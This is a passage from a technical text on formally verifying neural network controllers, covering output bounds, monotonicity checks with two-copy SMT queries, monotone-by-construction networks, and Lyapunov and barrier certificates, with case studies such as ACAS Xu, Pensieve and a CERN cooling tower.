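Proving that a controller's output stays within bounds does not show that the controller was trained well. A controller that keeps the cooling valve shut while the machine overheats still satisfies 0 ≤ u ≤ 100. Clipping the output to this range can also hide poor training, because a network whose raw output swings between −400 and 900 then looks like one that switches between fully off and fully on.

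But the clip protects the equipment even if the network is poor. If a command above 100 would damage the drive, the clip prevents that command whatever the network computes, and the proof remains valid after retraining. For such physical limits, a wrapper with a short proof is better protection than a learned bound that took hours to prove and has to be proved again after every change to the weights. The objection matters when someone presents the bound as a property of the network itself.

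An engineer can check the output both before and after the clip. A query on the raw output z might establish that it stays in [−5, 105], so that the clip never changes it by more than 5. With a scaled tanh, any limit tighter than the imposed one depends on the learned part of the network, but the solver can still avoid reasoning about tanh. Because tanh is always increasing, u ≤ 90 holds exactly when z ≤ ln 3 (about 1.099). If the rest of the network consists of ReLU units, checking this bound on z is an ordinary query with linear cases.

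A bound proved in real arithmetic can also fail in floating-point code because some invalid operations, such as infinity minus infinity, return the special value NaN ("not a number"). Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so in Python, min(max(z, 0), 100) returns NaN when z is NaN, whereas min(max(0, z), 100) returns 0. The two expressions are equal for every real z, so a proof in real arithmetic doesn't distinguish between them.

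### Score limits in the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks have no such wrapper on their scores, so Katz and colleagues had to work through the trained weights. They proved for 41 networks that the "clear of conflict" score stays within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The maximum depth of nested case splits averaged 47 over those networks.

Two related properties compare a network's scores for the same input. The network recommends the advice with the lowest score, which should never be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this under two different sets of conditions on all 42 networks tested, in an average of about 11 minutes per network for one set and 5 for the other. Another property failed because one network could recommend something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was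 large and the previous advice was "weak left". Simulations had already shown this discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The eight queries that Z3 failed to solve tested the simplest kind of bound, whether a given score could reach a given constant. In every case it could. CVC4, another SMT solver, also solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Katz and colleagues attribute the failures to the solvers' exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLU units. Gurobi, which solves mixed-integer problems in floating point, solved three queries in about a second each and timed out whenever it had to split cases.

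These networks are now routine test cases. The 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues included 186 queries about them, with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas some of the original runs had taken days. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), six tools proved one aircraft query in between 1.7 and 18.7 seconds, although other queries took some tools up to 114 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since most of the 2026 entrants ran on graphics processors.

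The winner in 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Marabou was not among the 13 ranked tools. A specialised verifier is now the obvious choice for proving a bound on a large network, while general SMT solvers remain useful for short programs that mix logic with products and quotients. Fast verifiers can still give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

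The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples, which matters when an output can reach its bound exactly. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the conditions, so a proof that an output never exceeds 100 and a counterexample that gives exactly 100 could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer no longer overrules another tool's proof.

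### An option the video controller never prefers

A bound can also apply to the difference between two outputs. Pensieve is a neural network that picks one of six bit rates for the next few seconds of a streamed video. Its 25 inputs include recent network speeds, the amount of video already in the buffer and its previous choice. Earlier studies noticed that it rarely picked 1,200 kilobits per second, even when conditions seemed ideal for that rate, but they covered only a limited set of recorded connections. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) turned this observation into a proof in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*.

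Pensieve has about 110,000 parameters, many more than an aircraft network, and its last step is a softmax, which uses exponentials to convert six scores into probabilities. Dethise and colleagues left the softmax out of the formula because it preserves the order of the scores. The most likely choice is 1,200 exactly when its score is at least as high as the other five, so the negated property is five linear inequalities on a single run. They used CPLEX, a mixed-integer solver that computes to a precision of 10^−8, instead of an SMT solver. They also wrote the two cases of each ReLU unit as implications. This avoids the large constant in the usual mixed-integer encoding, so they didn't need limits on every input.

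The first query fixed the conditions that should favour 1,200: a constant measured speed of 1,200, a previous choice of 1,200 and a moderately full buffer. The solver found no input where 1,200 was the most likely choice. The researchers then removed as many conditions as they could, and the result still held with only the last four speed measurements fixed at 1,200 and every other input free.

According to the paper's introduction, no input at all makes this bit rate the most likely choice, but the proof covers only inputs with those four measurements. The proof also doesn't rule out the bit rate entirely, because Pensieve draws its choice at random according to the probabilities and so still picks 1,200 occasionally.

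This provable property is a defect, unlike a limit that protects equipment. It means that an operator who pays to store every video at 1,200 kilobits per second has a controller that won't favour that version even on connections suited to it. Most of the study's properties took less than 20 seconds to check, but the check of one, about the effect of wrong delay measurements, reached the one-hour limit without a result.

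### Fan speed in a CERN cooling tower

Engineers at CERN checked a learned bound that turned out to be false. The Large Hadron Collider's cooling towers have three modes, including ventilation, in which a fan draws air through the tower. An optimiser can plan the mode and fan speed by predicting the water temperature, but it needs more memory and computing power than the plant's industrial control computers can spare. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2023) studies a small network that imitates the optimiser. The network has four hidden layers of eight units each, reads three temperatures and returns a mode and a fan speed. It was a preliminary version, and CERN's slides about the work, *BE ICS activities*, stress that it was not yet in use.

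In ventilation mode, the fan should run at 60 to 100 percent of full speed. The network had learned this range from examples, and nothing clipped its output to that range. Z3 found a counterexample in 1,049 seconds. PLCverif, CERN's tool, took 2,469 seconds, but it worked directly on the control computer's program, so nobody had to translate the network by hand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then ran the counterexample in a simulator of that computer and confirmed the fault.

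The simulator run matters because the published listing contains an error. Most of its assertions have the form "not (violation)", but the fan speed assertion lacks the "not". If PLCverif had checked it in that form, it would have reported inputs with an acceptable fan speed as counterexamples. The simulator run confirmed a fault, which suggests that the error is only in the printed version.

Clipping the speed to between 60 and 100 percent would have made the property true immediately and protected the fan from the wrong command. It would also have hidden that, at some temperatures, the network combines ventilation mode with a speed outside that mode's range. For a preliminary network, finding this error is more useful than guaranteeing the range.

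The only property that passed was that the scores for the three modes are never negative. A softmax produces these scores, so they are positive by definition. The researchers checked anyway because an arithmetic overflow might break this guarantee, and PLCverif found no violation in 11 seconds. However, the check may miss some overflows. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an exponential that overflows becomes infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. Since NaN doesn't count as less than 0, an assertion that forbids only negative values wouldn't catch it.

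The researchers also used queries to look for behaviour they wanted. For each mode and each of four fan-speed ranges, they asked whether some combination of temperatures leads to it. Here they wanted the solver to find a solution, since a mode that no input can trigger probably points to a design error, much like Pensieve's neglected bit rate. The solvers found solutions, but slowly, with Z3 averaging about 450 seconds per mode and PLCverif more than 4,900. The specialised verifier nnenum took less than a second, but it couldn't check the fan-speed limit because that property involves both outputs and nnenum supported only networks with one output.

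Exhaustive testing outperformed both Z3 and PLCverif on the fan-speed limit. The program reads each temperature to one decimal place, which leaves 51 · 41 · 131 = 273,921 possible input combinations within the declared range. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested all of them in 288 seconds and checked every property at once. For inputs on that grid, such a test is as conclusive as a proof. But this method quickly becomes impractical as input variables are added. At the same speed, a fourth variable with 100 possible values would raise the time to 8 hours, and a fifth like it to more than a month.

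## Proving monotone responses

A controller can keep its output within every limit and still respond in the wrong direction, for example by closing a cooling valve as the machine heats up. A bound on a single run can't rule this out, because detecting the fault requires comparing the outputs for two inputs.

### The definition and its neighbours

Let k be the controller, D the declared range and i the input to be raised. The response to input i is monotone if

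```
for all x and y in D with  x_i ≤ y_i  and  x_j = y_j for every other input j:
    k(x) ≤ k(y)
```

This is the rising version. For a heating valve, which should close as the room warms up, the last inequality is reversed.

The definition above requires all other inputs to stay equal. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) calls this weak monotonicity. Almost no useful controller could satisfy the paper's strong version, which lets the other inputs change freely. Two input vectors with the same x_i would each need an output no larger than the other's, so their outputs would have to be equal, and the controller could depend only on input i.

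If several inputs should each increase the output, they can be checked one at a time, because raising them all together is equivalent to raising them in turn. This works only if every intermediate point lies in the declared range. A side condition such as S < M can exclude some of those points, in which case the joint property must be checked with a separate query.

Monotonicity restricts the direction in which a controller's output changes, but not the size of the change. A slope bound limits how fast the output changes in either direction, and robustness to noise limits how far it moves when the inputs shift slightly. An on-off thermostat is monotone, but a change of 0.01 degrees at its threshold switches the heating from full to off, so it has neither a bounded slope nor much robustness. The cooling rule u = 50 − 0.1·T has a gentle slope and hardly reacts to noise, but it reduces cooling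 as the temperature rises, when it should increase it.

A constant controller is monotone because the definition allows equal outputs, so a cooling valve that never opens passes the monotonicity check. To rule this out, an engineer can ask the solver to find two temperatures between which the valve opens by at least, for example, 50 percentage points. Here "satisfiable" is the desired result, though it only shows that the valve responds somewhere in the temperature range.

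### Two copies of the controller in one query

The usual way to check monotonicity is a two-copy encoding. The query contains the controller's formula twice. The copies share the inputs that stay fixed but have separate variables for the raised input and everything computed from it. The query also requires the raised input to be larger in the second copy and the outputs to violate the expected order.

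Sharma and Wehrheim give a small example, a decision tree for bank loans. It uses the length of the applicant's current contract and the applicant's income in thousands of dollars:

```
contract < 10  and  income < 30:   no loan
contract < 10  and  income ≥ 30:   high loan
contract ≥ 10  and  income < 50:   medium loan
contract ≥ 10  and  income ≥ 50:   high loan
```

A longer contract should never reduce the loan. Z3 receives two copies of these four rules, one for each input, together with the constraints that contract1 ≤ contract2, income1 = income2 and the second loan is smaller. It returns a counterexample in which income is 30 and lengthening the contract from 9 to 10 lowers the loan from high to medium. The tree classifies all five of its training examples correctly, and those examples contain no such reversal.

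Each copy has four leaves, so there are 16 pairs of leaves. The second loan is smaller in five of them, and four of those five contradict the conditions on contract and income. The remaining pair covers every income from 30 up to 50, so the fault is much wider than the single point Z3 returned.

For a neural network, the second copy doubles the number of ReLU units and can square the number of case combinations. When only one input rises, the sum entering each first-layer unit moves in a known direction. If it moves up, a unit that is active in the lower copy must also be active in the raised copy, which leaves three possible combinations per unit instead of four. In deeper layers, changes in the previous layer can push a unit's sum in opposite directions, so this saving is usually lost.

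The second copy of the network does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, as is checking output bounds. (A problem is in co-NP if a counterexample, when one exists, can be checked quickly.) A tool that checks bounds can therefore also decide monotonicity without modification. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves hardness by translating a SAT formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, so even telling a constant controller from a non-monotone one is hard in the worst case.

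One way to avoid the second copy is to have the solver search for the network's smallest slope in the chosen input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its response is monotone increasing if and only if no piece slopes downwards in that input. Another way is to vary a single number. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a network that detects wildfires, puts a linear layer in front of the network so that one scaling factor determines the whole input. This makes each query small, but the query covers only one pair of background and target from the data set and leaves out most of the input range.

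### A drop of one tenth

The two-unit network from the earlier sections becomes non-monotone if one weight changes from 1 to 1.1:

u = ReLU(x) − 1.1 · ReLU(x − 1), with x in [0, 2].

Up to x = 1 the output equals x. After that it is 1.1 − 0.1·x, which falls slowly. The output stays between 0 and 1, so the old output bound still holds, but x = 1 gives 1 and x = 2 gives 0.9. In the two-copy query, y is the raised input and v its output:

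```
0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ 2
u = ReLU(x) − 1.1 · ReLU(x − 1)
v = ReLU(y) − 1.1 · ReLU(y − 1)
v < u
```

Three cases cover all the possibilities:

- If x and y are both at most 1, then v − u = y − x, which is never negative.
- If both are at least 1, then v − u = −0.1·(y − x). The lowest value is −0.1, at x = 1 and y = 2.
- If x ≤ 1 ≤ y, then v − u = 1.1 − 0.1·y − x, and the lowest value is again −0.1 at the same pair.

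The query is satisfiable, and the solver might return x = 1 and y = 2 as a counterexample. If the engineer accepts drops of up to 0.1, the last line can be changed to v < u − 0.1. No pair satisfies the new query, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that no drop exceeds 0.1.

The network is the same in both cases. The engineer has proved that no rise in x, however large, lowers the output by more than 0.1. A drop of that size is harmless if the output is measured in percentage points of valve opening, but may not be if it is measured as a fraction of the full range. The proof also leaves no margin for rounding, so a tolerance of 0.11 would be safer.

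One can search for the smallest tolerance that the solver can prove, using the same repeated halving that finds an unknown output limit. This gives the size of the worst drop, which is more informative than a pass at a fixed tolerance.

Many properties also consider only steps in which the input rises by at most ε. Without a tolerance, this limit doesn't weaken the property, because any longer rise is a chain of short ones (again, if the range has no gaps). With a tolerance d, it weakens the property a lot, because the output can move the wrong way by up to d at every step. For example, the rule u = 1 − x on [0, 1] responds in the wrong direction everywhere, but it passes with ε = 0.01 and d = 0.01. In general, a property with both a step limit and a tolerance accepts any wrong-way slope up to d/ε, which makes it closer to a bound on slope than to monotonicity.

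### diffRL and three networking controllers

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, ran two-copy queries on three neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Their tool, diffRL, works with properties of the form

```
for every x in the declared range and every allowed shift s:
    f(k(x), k(x + s)) ≤ d
```

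The function f compares the two outputs, and d is the tolerance. For robustness, every input may shift by up to ε in either direction, and f is the absolute difference of the outputs. For monotonicity, only the chosen input shifts, and only in one direction. The formula printed for a rising response has its sign reversed, so it limits rises instead of drops. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, but a solver given the printed formula would check the wrong property.

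Zangooei and colleagues contrast their properties with earlier work, which they describe as checking controllers only around fixed inputs and fixed actions. This description is a little unfair to Dethise and colleagues, whose proof about Pensieve's neglected bit rate concerned one fixed action but constrained only four inputs.

Two of the controllers choose the highest-scoring action from a list. Existing verifiers can't bound the chosen action as a number, so diffRL splits the property into several queries. It lists all pairs of actions that would break the property and creates one query for each pair, to check whether action A can have the highest score in one copy while action B has the highest score in the other. Each of these two conditions is a set of linear inequalities. The property fails if and only if at least one of the queries has a solution.

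| Controller | Inputs | Network | Output | Queries per monotone property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 25 | 27,142 or 103,174 parameters | one of 6 video bit rates | 6 |
| CMARS | 19 | two or three layers of 32 units | one of 15 or 30 allocation levels | 28 or 105 |
| Aurora | 9 | three layers of 128 units | mean change in sending rate | 1 |

Pensieve should not lower the bit rate when the measured network speed rises or the video buffer is fuller. CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users, should not give a group more capacity when the other groups' demand rises, or less when the group's own signal gets worse. Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data, should not switch from speeding up to slowing down when more packets arrive safely or delays shrink. Each controller also had one robustness property.

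All properties used a shift of at most 0.01, and the tolerances were generous. For Pensieve, the tolerance d was 3 levels. The text counts only drops of more than d as violations, but the six listed pairs include drops of exactly three levels, and the query counts for CMARS also fit a rule that includes drops of exactly d. Even under this stricter rule, drops of one or two levels pass, so a controller could go from the highest bit rate to the lowest as the network got faster and satisfy the property, provided it dropped one level at a time in well-separated steps.

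Aurora draws its action at random around the mean its network computes, so the property compares means. A violation requires one mean of at least 0.25 and another of −0.25 or less, so a fall from 0.24 to −3 doesn't count. With means of exactly 0.25 and −0.25, the chance that the two sampled actions point in opposite directions is 48 percent by the paper's formula (about 40 percent in its text).

The declared ranges covered between 60 and 100 percent of each input's operating limits, centred on the middle. For Aurora's nine inputs, covering 70 percent of each covers only 0.7^9, or about 4 percent, of the full input volume. The narrower ranges also exclude extreme values. At 60 percent, Pensieve's buffer is never less than a fifth full, although the property about the buffer matters most when the buffer is nearly empty.

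For Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three properties at 70 percent. At 100 percent, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi refuted all three, while Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN reached the 600-second limit on each. An engineer who stopped at 70 percent would have missed the violations of all three properties nearer the edges.

For Pensieve, the verifiers settled most queries at 60 and 80 percent, and proofs clearly outnumbered refutations, especially for the buffer property. Closer to 100 percent, a larger share of queries timed out, most of all for robustness, but some were still proved or refuted.

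About 45 percent fewer queries went unresolved for the smaller Pensieve network than for the larger one, although the two earned almost the same reward throughout training. This is a strong reason to train the smallest network that performs well enough. Among the CMARS networks with 15 levels, the three-layer version also had more violations and more timeouts than the two-layer one.

Zangooei and colleagues also checked the Pensieve networks at several points during training. Later versions of the larger network violated the speed property on fewer queries than early versions did. But a few violations remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training.

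No verifier was best on every network. Marabou, the SMT-based verifier, couldn't process Pensieve because that network splits its input into groups. On the larger Pensieve network, about 60 percent of the settled queries were settled by either Gurobi or alpha-beta-CROWN, but not both. On CMARS, Gurobi was the only tool to settle every query for the two-layer networks. For three layers and 15 levels, Marabou found up to 30 percent more violations than Gurobi. For three layers and 30 levels, alpha-beta-CROWN finished every query, but the paper also reports that it found fewer violations than Marabou. If both remarks concern the same network, the two tools gave contradictory answers to at least one query, so one of them is wrong. The comparison may also disadvantage alpha-beta-CROWN, since the paper lists no graphics processor.

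In the most striking counterexample, which concerned robustness, a CMARS controller with 30 levels allocated 3 units of radio capacity in a lightly loaded network, and a shift of just 0.001 in its inputs raised this to 29. Another controller's allocation dropped from 9 units to 1 under moderate load. The researchers considered the counterexamples to monotonicity realistic corner cases that were probably rare in the training data, and they suggested using such cases for retraining.

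### Training for monotonicity

Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues tried retraining on counterexamples in their 2020 paper, *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, with networks that predict fuel consumption, house prices, heart disease and income. After ordinary training, the networks were far from monotone. On the fuel data, up to half of the data points had a counterexample, and on another data set up to 98 percent did.

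Their method alternates between training and solving. For each training point, the solver searches for the worst violation involving that point, and the next round of training includes these violations. This reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62 percent on average. It also lowered the prediction error on the regression tasks, at best from 14.37 to 11.66 for house prices. But the method rarely removed all the violations, so it gives no guarantee.

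A second technique guarantees monotonicity by correcting the output while the network is in use. The upper envelope replaces k(x) with the network's largest output at x or at any lower value of the chosen input. For the network with the 1.1 weight, the envelope rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The lower envelope uses the smallest output at x or above, so it levels off at 0.9. Both envelopes are monotone whatever the network computes. They return only values that the network produces within the range, so any fixed output bound proved for the network still holds.

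Accuracy hardly changed. On the fuel data, the error went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, and on the classification tasks it stayed the same to two decimal places. However, every prediction requires a solver call. Each call took a few seconds because one of the two points is already known, whereas finding the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the range took 48 minutes. A few seconds is acceptable when predicting a house price but far too slow for most controllers.

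### Monotone by construction

A network can also be designed to be monotone whatever weights training produces. The simplest way is to allow only nonnegative weights and nondecreasing activation functions. Each layer then preserves the order of its inputs, so the whole network does too.

With ReLU units, networks built by this recipe can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, as Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) recall in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. They cannot represent the response of a valve that opens with rising temperature and levels off at 100 percent, or even the plain two-unit network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Alavi and colleagues make such functions representable by taking minima and maxima of monotone parts, as in min(ReLU(x), 1). They prove that their networks can approximate any continuous, bounded monotone function with bounded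 partial derivatives as closely as desired. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) mentions another remedy, which mixes activation functions that level off with ones that don't, and notes that limiting the depth of monotone networks still reduces their expressiveness.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) presents networks built from adjustable curves. Each coefficient of a curve equals the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive, so the curve can only rise. On standard benchmarks, the network performs about as well as other monotone networks, scoring 69.6 percent against 69.5 on one classification task and 68.7 against 70.1 on another. These figures don't show how much worse a monotone network performs than an unrestricted one.

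On artificial data whose true function was monotone, the restriction greatly reduced the error. With four inputs, the median error fell from 105 to 0.01. Krasnov and colleagues also prove that a network extracting features from data may need up to twice as many features if all of them must be monotone, because each non-monotone feature splits into a rising and a falling part. This result applies to features that another program then uses, so doubling the size of a controller doesn't help if its single output has to rise and then fall.

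When the required direction of a response is certain, building monotonicity into the controller seems clearly better than checking it afterwards, because the guarantee still holds after retraining and needs no query over two copies of the controller. Checking is still necessary for existing controllers, for machine-written programs such as the steel-rolling controllers, and when an engineer wants to find out whether training alone has produced the right response.

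### When a good controller is not monotone

A ventilation fan should speed up as a room gets warmer, but it should stop at temperatures that indicate a fire, because fresh air feeds the flames. A fan whose speed never dropped as the temperature rose would be dangerous in a fire. Allowing a tolerance for drops in speed wouldn't help, because the tolerance would have to be as large as the fan's whole speed range. The engineer should split the declared temperature range at the shutoff temperature, require a rising response between any two temperatures below it, and check separately that the fan stops above it.

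Some tasks can't be split this cleanly. To swing a hanging pendulum upright with a weak motor, a controller first has to push in the direction of motion to build up speed, then push against the lean near the top. The right torque depends on angle and speed together, and it doesn't consistently rise or fall as the angle increases.

Holding all other inputs fixed can also produce combinations that never occur. Pensieve receives both the speed and the duration of recent downloads. Speed multiplied by duration gives the size of the video segment, so raising the speed alone implies a larger segment. A counterexample may therefore use measurements that no real connection produces. Zangooei and colleagues reply that a proof covering too many combinations still holds for the real ones, and that further conditions can exclude an unrealistic counterexample. For the cooling valve, one such condition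 must exclude M = S, where the quotient is undefined.

Sivaraman and colleagues warn that their tools work just as well when the user specifies monotonicity in the wrong input. A solver can't detect this mistake, and in a network that is monotone by construction, the only sign of it is poorer performance.

For controllers that need both rising and falling responses, *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) trains a network as the difference of two monotone networks, g(x) − h(x). This keeps part of the benefit of monotonicity, since bounding the output over a range from a to b takes only two evaluations. The output lies between g(a) − h(b) and g(b) − h(a).

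The network with the 1.1 weight already has this form. With g = ReLU(x) and h = 1.1 · ReLU(x − 1), the method bounds the output on [0, 2] by −1.1 and 2. Writing the same function as min(x, 1) − 0.1 · ReLU(x − 1) gives bounds of −0.1 and 1, much closer to the true range of 0 to 1. Because different splits of one function can give very different bounds, Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the bounds to the training objective. The architecture reduced accuracy only slightly. The share of variation that the network explained fell from 99.4 to 98.8 percent on a pendulum model with three layers, and from 99.97 to 99.93 percent on a model of connected water tanks.

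## From properties of the controller to safety of the closed loop

Proofs of output bounds and monotonicity can't show where the controller's actions lead, because their queries contain no model of the machine.

### A correct valve and an overheated machine

Take the cooling valve with a setpoint of 50 degrees and a temperature limit of 80, so that u = 100 · clip((T − 50)/30, 0, 1). Its output provably stays between 0 and 100 percent and never falls as T rises. Suppose the machine heats up by 6 degrees per minute and a fully open valve removes 12:

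```
T_next = T + 6 − 0.12·u
```

If the temperature starts at 50 degrees, it climbs towards 65, where the half-open valve removes as much heat as the machine produces. The gap to 65 shrinks by 40 percent each minute, so the temperature never comes near 80.

Now let the valve respond to a reading that is four minutes old, with the machine at 50 degrees until minute 0:

| Minute | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
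|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 50 | 74 | 80 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 80 | 50 | 45.2 | 50 |
| Valve opening (%) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

The machine exceeds its limit from minute 6 to minute 8, and this cycle repeats every 18 minutes forever. The valve rule is unchanged, and both proofs still hold.

The fault comes from combining the delay with a steep response. Near 65 degrees, each extra degree in the reading makes the valve remove another 0.4 degrees per minute, a gain of 0.4. Without a delay, the loop would settle at any gain below 2, but with a four-minute delay the gain has to be below 2·sin(10°), or about 0.35. A valve with a steeper response, jumping from closed to fully open at 65 degrees, is also bounded and monotone, but it does worse and lets the machine reach 92 degrees.

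To rule this out, the engineer has to add a model of the machine and an argument that covers all later times. The model must include the delay, so its state consists of the present temperature and the last four. A single query could then cover several time steps, with one copy of the controller for each, much as Scheibler and colleagues did for the cart-pole, but the proof would hold only for those steps. For the delayed valve, a query over five minutes would prove that the temperature stays at or below 80 during that time, even though it exceeds 80 in the sixth minute.

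### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Proofs of safety over unlimited time usually rely on a certificate, a function of the state that satisfies certain inequalities. The solver checks these inequalities for a single step or instant, and a theorem extends the result to all later times.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at an equilibrium x*. It resembles an energy that the system keeps losing. If the loop moves from state x to state g(x) in each step, the conditions are

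```
V(x*) = 0
V(x) > 0          for every other x
V(g(x)) < V(x)    for every other x
```

If a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) describes the loop, the last condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, where the left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory.

For the valve without delay, V = (T − 65)² works. Between 50 and 80 degrees, each step multiplies V by 0.36. Outside that range, the valve is fully closed or fully open, and the temperature moves 6 degrees towards 65. The query "T ≠ 65 and V(g(T)) ≥ V(T)" therefore has no solution. The query has to exclude the equilibrium because V can't fall there, and if the solver has a tolerance, the query also has to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium.

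Edwards and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov function proves only that some region of starting states converges, without giving its size or shape. To prove convergence from a particular set of starting states, one needs a level β such that the region V ≤ β contains the whole set and the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout that region. A trajectory cannot leave such a region because V decreases along it, but it can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere inside.

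A system can also pass through dangerous states on its way to the equilibrium. A barrier certificate B addresses this by separating the starting states from the unsafe ones:

```
B(x) ≤ 0             for every starting state
B(x) > 0             for every unsafe state
∇B(x) · f(x) < 0     wherever B(x) = 0
```

A trajectory would have to cross the surface B = 0 from below to become unsafe, and it cannot, because the third condition makes B decrease at every point of that surface. In a discrete-time model, the state could jump across the surface without touching it, so the third condition becomes "if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0". The conditions do not require progress, so a controller that stalls in a safe place satisfies all three.

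### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

Finding a certificate traditionally takes insight into the physics. Edwards and colleagues automate the search by training a neural network as the candidate and passing it to an SMT solver, which either verifies the required inequalities or returns a state where one fails. The learner adds that state to its training data and produces a new candidate. The same procedure can train the controller alongside the certificate.

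The valve without delay shows the procedure at work. Let the starting temperatures be 50 to 60 degrees and the unsafe ones everything above 80, and let the learner try candidates of the form B = T − c:

1. With c = 55, the solver returns T = 60, a starting state where B is 5 instead of 0 or less.
2. With c = 62, it returns T = 62. The next temperature is 63.2, so the state leaves the region that should contain it.
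3. With c = 70, every temperature up to 70 leads to one of at most 68. All three queries are unsatisfiable, and the machine stays at or below 70 degrees for ever.

With the four-minute delay, no c passes. The solver can always return a state in which the temperature is c now and was 50 four minutes ago, so the valve is closed and the next temperature is c + 6. That loop is in fact unsafe, but in general a failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Edwards and colleagues cite a theorem that every safe system has a barrier certificate of the kind they use, but the learner may be unable to represent it or never find it.

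An early study of a trained controller ended in this kind of uncertainty. In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum with a fuzzy controller, which blends the outputs of overlapping if-then rules. They tuned the controller with expert knowledge and a genetic algorithm, then rewrote it as 36 polynomial pieces so that Z3 could handle it.

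Z3 proved that the controller gives negative feedback whenever the angle error and its rate of change have the same sign, meaning that the torque has that sign too. The property excludes states where the error and its rate have opposite signs, because the correct direction of the torque then depends on their sizes. The researchers also planted a wrong rule to test their set-up, and Z3 found it.

To prove stability, they proposed the function V = ω²/2 + 243·(1 − cos θ), where θ is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular velocity. V did not rise at any point tested in simulation, but in 8 of the 36 pieces Z3 found states where it does. Another 5,000 simulated runs from those pieces suggested that the controller was stable, but the proof remained inconclusive.

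Z3 also rejected the candidate for an ordinary linear controller, with torque −113·θ − 7.6·ω and 334 in place of 243. Here the candidate was clearly at fault. It rises only in a thin strip where θ and ω have the same sign and ω is below 0.05 in size. The tested range extends to 1.628, so a grid of test points can easily miss the strip. If 169.5·θ² − 14.715·(1 − cos θ) replaces the cosine term, the rate of change of V is exactly −22.8·ω², which is never positive, so this slightly different formula proves that the linear controller is stable.

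### VerSAILLE and the safety envelope

In the procedures above, the solver has to handle the controller, the physics and the certificate together. Sometimes the physics can be dealt with beforehand. In the valve loop without delay, the next temperature is at most 80 exactly when u ≥ (T − 74)/0.12. Any controller that satisfies this lower limit for every T up to 80 keeps the machine safe indefinitely, provided the temperature starts at or below 80. Checking the limit is an ordinary output-bound query with a bound that depends on the input, and it needs no model of the machine.

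*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does the same for systems described by differential equations, using a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a set of actions in each state instead of choosing one. It requires an existing proof that every controller inside the envelope is safe, written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous physics. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition on the state that stays true as long as the controller picks permitted actions.

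An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that determines whether a given action is permitted in a given state. The query for the network is then

```
the state satisfies the invariant
and the network's action is not permitted
```

If this query has no solution, the network always acts within the envelope while the invariant holds, and the envelope's proof guarantees that the invariant still holds at the next decision. By induction, the system is safe for unlimited time, even though the verifier's input contains no differential equations.

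The running example of Teuber and colleagues is a car that must not hit the car ahead. A simplified version of the condition shows what the network has to satisfy. Let p be the gap, w the closing speed, b the strongest braking, and τ the longest time between decisions. While the gap is closing, an acceleration a is permitted if the car could still brake in time afterwards:

```
p − w·τ − a·τ²/2  >  (w + a·τ)²/(2b)
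```

Suppose the gap is 22 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, b = 5 and τ = 1. The network must not accelerate by 2, because that would leave 11 metres when the car would need 14.4 to brake. It may coast, because that leaves 12 metres and the car needs only 10.

The condition contains the square of the network's output, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations and sends the resulting queries to an existing verifier. When a candidate counterexample appears, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is a single linear function and checks the condition exactly there. It can list all the regions where the network violates the condition, which an engineer can assign to a backup controller. The researchers applied Mosaic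 to networks for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, proving safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapping the unsafe regions in others.

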